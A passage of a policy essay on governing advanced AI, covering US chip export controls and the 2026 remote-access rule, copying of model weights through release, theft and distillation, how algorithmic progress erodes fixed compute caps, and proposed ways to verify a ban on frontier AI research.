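The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, as well as the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

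Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on officials being able to know who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted companies from renting chips abroad. The controls themselves do not give officials any of these abilities.

The export controls have had large gaps. Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese developers kept close to the frontier partly by using Nvidia chips that were smuggled in or housed in data centres just outside China. Huawei also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about 510,000 of which depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

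Renting computing power abroad has been just as important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and may reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year.

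A rule that the US Commerce Department put into effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), describes its purpose as making sure that companies cannot get round the existing restrictions by using computers in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the text, sets out the main changes:

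- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because of the risk of diversion, although many sales to American-owned companies there are exempt.

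The threshold for a "significant" amount is quite low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. That many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies far beyond frontier training, including to many companies that only want to run models for their customers. A safety treaty would have no reason to set its threshold so low.

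The same rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The United States has tightened its control of hardware while giving up a control on weights, a policy that the three properties of compute roughly support.

### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers expect the November rule to hurt them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Moonshot may keep some access, because Washington could grant licences. But the forecast suggests that one of China's best laboratories cannot easily replace American chips with Chinese ones.

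The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country with a seventh to a ninth of its rival's compute is 20 to 22 months behind. Yet Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by only six to nine months. Chinese developers have made up the difference with efficient methods, rented chips and training on the outputs of American models. If the United States succeeds in cutting off access to rented chips, the two leads may move closer together.

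China would probably trail in chips even without the controls, so what it would buy if it could is a better measure of the controls' effect than the whole gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year.

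The Council uses this figure to argue against loosening the controls. It overstates its case by adding that Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output.

The controls have not kept China below the thresholds in Western law. On the assumptions in the table, Horinger alone could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. An embargo can delay a rival and limit the size of its largest runs. Keeping the rival below a fixed threshold would require its agreement, or far tighter control of chips than the United States has managed so far.

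### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

Many critics argue that the controls backfire by forcing China to build its own chip industry. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

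Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and consider it unlikely to catch up by 2030, partly because of export controls. Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's for running models than for training them. At Epoch AI's rough price estimates, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and generating text depends heavily on bandwidth. China could therefore become self-sufficient in chips for running AI long before it can train frontier models on its own chips.

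It is harder to say how far the controls caused this effort. China was building up its chip industry years before the AI boom. But its AI developers have preferred Western chips whenever they could get them, largely because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By restricting access to Western chips, the United States gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. The critics are probably right that the controls sped up the effort, though supply has not yet caught up with demand.

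Chinese self-sufficiency would ruin an embargo but would do less harm to a treaty. China's production is also concentrated in a few companies, chiefly Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, and inspectors could count chips at their factories as well as at TSMC's, though they would need Beijing's permission. At present, the United States and its partners could keep records of most of the world's advanced chips without asking China. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking, while monitoring devices built into the chips would take years to develop and install.

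The controls have already damaged diplomacy, as the Chinese reaction to Amodei's proposal showed, and some American writers add to the suspicion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". A government that reads this has good reason to suspect that an international system for tracking chips would serve the same purpose. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies may also cause resentment in Brazil or Malaysia, whose cooperation such a system would need.

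But the controls also give Washington something to trade. The three million H200s in the Council's example would be worth far more to China than another statement of shared principles. Trading chips for restraint would be risky, because the United States could not take the chips back if China broke its word, and the chips would add to the compute available for a breakout. The two governments have kept the subject out of their AI talks, so nobody knows what China would offer in return.

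China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies must register exports of technologies on the proposed list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

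The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, a sensible concession because licensing cannot undo publication. China controls few of the physical bottlenecks in AI chip supply, so its draft has to rely on licensing things that people can copy.

The draft also undermines one version of the argument from rivalry. Both powers now accept that some AI should not cross borders freely, and cite security or misuse as a reason. But each has adopted or proposed limits to protect itself, not in exchange for limits by the other, so they are still far from a common rule.

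### "Just distributed computing"

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024), a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects governing AI as a distinct technology. He argues that "AI" is a label for many different applications of machine learning, which run on a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software that has been growing since the 1950s. *It's just distributed computing*, a version of the same argument, uses three short case studies to show that large-scale machine learning, and the policy worries that come with it, have been around since the rise of the internet.

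*Rethinking AI Governance* objects on practical grounds that a state that wanted to govern AI would have to control data, chips, the internet, cloud companies and software all at once. No government could do that well, and one that tried would be involved in almost everything people do with computers.

This is a strong argument against broad rules for "AI", and it explains why so many general AI laws are vague. It is a weaker argument against a compute threshold. A limit on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect ordinary computing, because hardly anyone outside AI uses 32,000 advanced chips for three months on one job. Some scientific simulations might come close, and a treaty could handle them with declarations.

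Mueller's objection may become stronger with time. If developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with much less compute, governments will have to lower the limit to keep it effective. Each reduction would bring more universities, companies and cloud customers under the rule. At some point, governing AGI would mean governing computing in general, as Mueller says it already does. The November 2026 rule, with its threshold of about 760 H100s, shows how quickly a hardware control can move in that direction when it is meant to restrain a rival.

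Developers no longer need to do a large training run in one place, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. This weakens any verification system that relies only on finding giant data centres.

Kryś and colleagues still consider compute important. Spreading a training run across more sites changes where the chips are but does not reduce the number of operations, so the companies and countries with the most chips keep their advantage, and export controls remain relevant. The run in the example still takes about 32,000 H100s and 45 MW of power for 90 days. Somebody has to make and buy those chips, so part of the task of detection moves from data centres back to chip factories, and there are far fewer of those to watch.

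Monitoring chip factories would miss the chips already in use. These amount to about 44 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than a thousand simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and no public register shows who owns them. But if the world's capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about eleven times as large in two years, and factory records started now would then cover roughly nine tenths of the world's AI compute. Those records would be useful for enforcing a cap near the frontier, where a developer needs large numbers of the newest chips, but much less useful for enforcing a cap low enough to be exceeded with the chips already in use today.

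## Copied models: open release, theft and imitation

Premise S2 is strongest after training, because chip records would show inspectors where somebody could train a model but not where the finished model went.

### What the file contains

The file is a list of weights with a short description of how they fit together. It doesn't include the training data or the training software, so a person who has it can run and adjust the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Tunguz. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive and would take about 12 hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. By comparison, the equipment and buildings for the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example cost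 about $2.5 billion.

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can correct a fault, block a customer or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some open models have almost no safeguards to begin with. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and sensitive biology, the model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If governments later decided that such a model was too dangerous, they would have to find every copy to remove it from use.

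### Release, theft and distillation

Most models that cross borders do so because the developer publishes the weights. The leading Chinese laboratories do this regularly, and some American companies do too. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which was that other companies could then run the model on their own chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity.

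Developers can also delay a release. In August 2026 Z.ai held the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work evidently did not remove this ability. After the release, Epoch AI found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

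Theft means taking the file without the developer's permission, by breaking into its network or with an insider's help. There is little public evidence of it. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted them online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems to benefit China, but he took documents rather than weights. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because a victim may not notice the theft and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

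The third route, distillation, copies what a model can do without copying its weights. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

In April 2026 the White House accused China-based groups of distilling American models on a large scale, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In a joint advisory that September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation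 the core of the companies' development strategy.

China rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

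The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, so the two governments disagree less about the technique than about permission to use it. They disagree more about how much it has helped China. Ten billion tokens would be a thousandth of the 10 trillion in the training example, so copied answers on that scale could not replace the main stage of training. They could still be very valuable in the later stages, where a model learns from good solutions to hard problems. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's results more simply, by the company's great skill and its work on this line of models since 2021, though distillation could also have contributed.

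Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the American chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from computing that American companies paid for. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's plan to stop distillation will worry Chinese laboratories much. Unlike theft, however, distillation requires the stronger model's answers, so outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer never lets them use.

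### How far open models trail

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. On 3 December 2026 the best one was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from an index that combines many tests into one score. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

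The gap looked wider in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI therefore estimated a lag of six to seven months, though Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, and its later results suggest that the gap has broadly held. On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out.

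How far open models appear to lag depends on the choice of tests as well as the choice of models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar material, so indexes that rely on public tests probably understate the lag.

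All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can already use. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is larger. Raschka acknowledges that the laboratories may have privately reached the same scores earlier. If Anthropic had finished Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi would have been five months behind rather than three.

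Chinese laboratories also have models before they publish them. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By Raschka's measure, Moonshot had therefore caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 in at most 52 days. A government should use the gap between laboratories to assess its rival, and the models anyone can download to assess the threat from criminals.

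### One copy and a million copies

A downloaded model still needs chips to run on. GLM-5.2, for example, whose size is public, takes up 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 24 chips, in three servers of eight, which leaves some memory for the computation itself.

A million copies need far fewer than 24 million chips, because the same 24 chips can work on many tasks at once. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token, so at two operations per weight, a token takes 8 × 10¹⁰ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate text, so suppose each runs at a fifth of the speed assumed for training, or 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. Each chip then produces 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than anyone types.

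| Copies working at once | H100s needed | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 34 kW |
| 1,000 | 72 | 100 kW |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| 100 million | 5 million | 7 GW |

The figures would be higher for copies that read long documents and lower with newer chips. A medium-sized company could afford to run the number of copies in the first two rows. Running a million copies would take more chips than the 90-day training run in the earlier example, and running a hundred million would take about a ninth of the world's AI compute.

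How much copying matters therefore depends on how much compute the danger requires. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one copy, and limits on large data centres won't prevent that. A state that wants to replace much of its workforce or run a vast research programme needs huge numbers of chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both had the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

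### Why limits must take effect before release

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes a strong version of the objection from copying. The debate was about who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Uren agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest allies that powerful hacking tools can no longer be kept from malicious users, because open models have nearly caught up. This argument is convincing for abilities that public models already have, but it doesn't apply to superintelligence, because there is no such model to copy.

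Copying also does little to produce the next frontier model, because it can bring a laggard up to the level of the model it copies but going further takes new training. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which the American agencies accuse of distillation, still expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses its foreign chips. If every state stopped at the same cap, copying would help the weaker ones reach it but would not take anyone past it.

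However, the theft of a model may become more dangerous as AI takes over more of AI research. A state that stole a model capable of doing that research would gain research capacity as well as a product. It would still need chips to run the model and carry out experiments, but it might need fewer if the research led to more efficient methods.

A rule that begins at release is too late, because the weights already exist and a thief or a careless employee can spread them before any regulator has seen a test result. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, so a usable model may exist weeks before the run ends. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have to limit training before or during the run and require developers to guard the weights from the first saved copy. Tests before release would still be useful for models below the limit, since some will be more dangerous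 than the compute used to train them would suggest.

Existing law only partly follows this logic. The EU's AI Act requires a notice that can come well before release, but it lets developers finish training.

Copying may even make restraint more attractive, because winning the race is worth less if rivals can reproduce the lead within months. In the payoff example, if the rival holds back, reducing the value of winning from 10 to 8 means that a state should hold back once the risk reaches 11%, rather than 20%. This supports Abiri's argument that short-lived leads are a poor reason to give up safety rules. The argument fails if a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive, as the people most worried about the race believe.

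### The case for open release

Limits on publishing weights would mean losing real benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. Neither needed a company's permission, and no company can take the models away. AISI also lists some kinds of safety research and private hosting among the benefits. With private hosting, a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone.

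Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can examine the model directly and repeat one another's experiments, which is harder when a company can change or withdraw the model at any time. This scrutiny is limited because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included full details of its training data.

The argument about power is the hardest to answer. If only a few companies or governments may hold the best models, everyone else depends on their prices and goodwill. A treaty that forbade open release but let the same few laboratories continue would deepen that dependence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warns instead that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

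Advocates of open models were tested in October 2026 by a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, regards it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the defences are working. Open models also help defenders find flaws, but defenders must then fix each flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that is still exposed.

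Most of the benefits of open release come from models well below the frontier. A cassava model that runs on a phone would be far below a cap on superintelligence, so a treaty could restrict publication only near the cap. But frontier models become ordinary over time, so any fixed limit will eventually restrict uses that people value.

Neither government has drawn such a line. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. By mid-October it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). China's draft export controls exempt open-source releases. A ban by one country would achieve little while the other kept publishing, so both would have to accept the limit. It would hurt China more, because its best laboratories rely on open release to reach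 customers they lack the chips to serve, while the best American models are already closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.

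## Better algorithms: why a fixed compute limit weakens, and proposals to restrict research

Guarding model weights and capping training runs both become less effective each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A treaty with a fixed FLOP limit would gradually lose its effect.

### How a fixed limit decays

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find a better network design, a better training procedure or better data. Suppose it improves r-fold a year. A capability that needs C₀ of compute today then needs C₀/r after one year and C₀/r² after two, so after t years it needs

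C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

It slips under a limit L after

t = log(C₀/L) / log r years.

One draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today requires 100 times that limit. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by r = 3 each year, the requirement will fall to the limit in log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. A developer could then legally train the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

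Chips also get cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that computing per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. In the earlier example, the equipment and buildings for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $2.5 billion. After 4.2 years, the same capability would take a hundredth of the operations, each at a third of the price, reducing the cost to about $8 million. That is still too expensive for McGinnis's garage, but many companies and universities could afford it.

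The formula needs two numbers that nobody knows well, C₀ and r. C₀ is uncertain because no one has built a superintelligence and measured how much compute it took. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and give it as a reason for setting their limit low.

### How fast methods improve

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study, and gives a range of 2 to 6. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts r at about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence, gives a best guess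 of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold progress a year, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could account for only 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

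| r | Source | Years until 10²⁶ falls to 10²⁴ | Years until it falls to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Epoch AI, statistical estimate | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | MIRI | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The last column matters because a single server with eight H100s can perform about 10²³ operations in a year. Once a dangerous capability needs no more than that, inspectors would have to find individual servers.

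The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Often there are only a few such models, and developers seldom publish their compute. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies an absurd 244-million-fold improvement a year. In MIRI's data, the estimated rate was about 30,000-fold a year at one capability level and 2-fold at the next level up. A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable for this reason, but agreed that followers catch up faster than 3-fold a year.

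Catching up is easier than leading, because followers can train on a stronger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Under a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, algorithms would probably improve quickly at first and more slowly later. The largest known runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers under the limit would spend some time catching up with existing models. After that, they would have no stronger model to copy. The slower rate would apply to superintelligence, though 3 is still a hopeful guess for that rate.

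### Why the price of AI is a different measure

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) gave a more precise-looking number, finding that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

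That is the price of running a finished model, whereas r concerns the compute needed to train one. The two can move in opposite directions, since a developer may use extra compute to train a small model that is cheaper to run. Prices also fall when chips improve or when competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

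With 13 in the decay formula, a 100-fold gap closes in 1.8 years. The price data are not a good reason to believe that figure, though it might turn out to be right.

### How much compute research needs

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips. If useful experiments needed huge clusters, a limit on compute would also reduce r, so it would weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

Barnett estimated the compute that the original researchers used for 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half also took no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which took around 10²¹ FLOP. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine. A single H100 could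 repeat them in about 28 hours.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The estimates of the compute behind past innovations are too low, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed laboratories. But researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully. The compute behind new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow research.

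Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Including others from published studies still gave a factor of less than 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

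Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total gain from better algorithms was 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain. The extrapolation is the weak point, because even the largest experiments used several powers of ten less compute than the runs they were meant to explain.

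The Transformer, which features in both studies, shows how their findings are compatible. Its inventors needed only one machine, but its full advantage appeared only when others trained much larger models. A small group with few chips could therefore have an important idea and fail to recognise its value. Practitioners report that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by researchers at the University of Chicago, similarly finds that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

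A compute limit would thus slow research without stopping it, and a lower limit would slow it more. Gundlach and colleagues find large gains at about 10²² FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁴ would leave researchers plenty of compute to test ideas like those of the past decade.

A shortage of chips may also push developers towards efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 made for export to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s for a Llama model that did no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Llama was not an especially efficient model. But the comparison gives no reason to expect a chip shortage to stop developers from finding better methods.

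Restricting research without limiting compute would not work well either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the problem that if known methods keep improving as training runs grow, developers can gain a great deal without inventing anything. This is a good reason for the draft treaty to include both kinds of restriction.

### Scher's 28 ways to check a research ban

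*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The most detailed study of how they could check compliance is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Barnett's MIRI colleague Scher. Scher does not settle which research a treaty should ban. Likely candidates are methods that make AI more capable in general, methods that would undermine inspection, and perhaps the design of better AI chips.

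Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret programme with its own hidden data centre. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has the most expertise but generally obeys the law. Rogue academics and small groups might continue the research out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach. Inspectors know where to find the companies, but the main difficulty with a secret programme is discovering that it exists.

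| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of research plans |
| Check what declared chips are doing | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, lists of approved models |
| Stop dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Limits on AI that can do AI research, security for algorithms and data |

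Five of the 28, including speeches by leaders and training courses for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense. Many of the rest already exist in other fields.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find a covert project. The model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the informant's family. It would also need its own funding for rewards, because nobody can collect a fine from a great power that runs a secret laboratory.

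A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after about 16 years, which shows both the value of informants and the risk of depending on them. Rewards might have led someone to defect sooner. But a secret AI project could be much smaller, and there might be only months to respond.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside the declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI auditors would have a harder job, because a reactor has instruments that show when something is wrong, while a new training method may be a few lines of code. An auditor expert enough to recognise it would also learn the company's secrets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

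Scher is therefore more hopeful about automated review, in which an AI system would read an organisation's code and experiment records and report only signs of a violation. This comes close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, but both sides would have to trust the reviewing system and be sure that it had seen everything.

Organisations might also have to register their research plans in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. This would prevent accidental violations and make it hard for a laboratory caught doing unregistered work to claim a misunderstanding. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer in 2017 would have had little reason to stop them.

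Scher also recommends checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still discover a better algorithm, but these checks would prevent it from using that algorithm on the large declared clusters.

### What a ban might achieve

Even an imperfectly enforced ban could greatly reduce research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

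As a rough calculation, cutting research effort to a tenth would stretch the 4.2 years in the example to 42 if progress were proportional to effort. The actual time would be shorter, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so losing nine tenths of them reduces progress by less than nine tenths. If progress rises with the square root of effort, the 4.2 years become about 13. Even 13 may be too high, because it assumes that the remaining researchers are typical, and a government that kept a secret programme would presumably choose the best ones.

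The number of people to monitor is fairly small. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers who matter, although the count could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one includes.

### Freedom, surveillance and unclear boundaries

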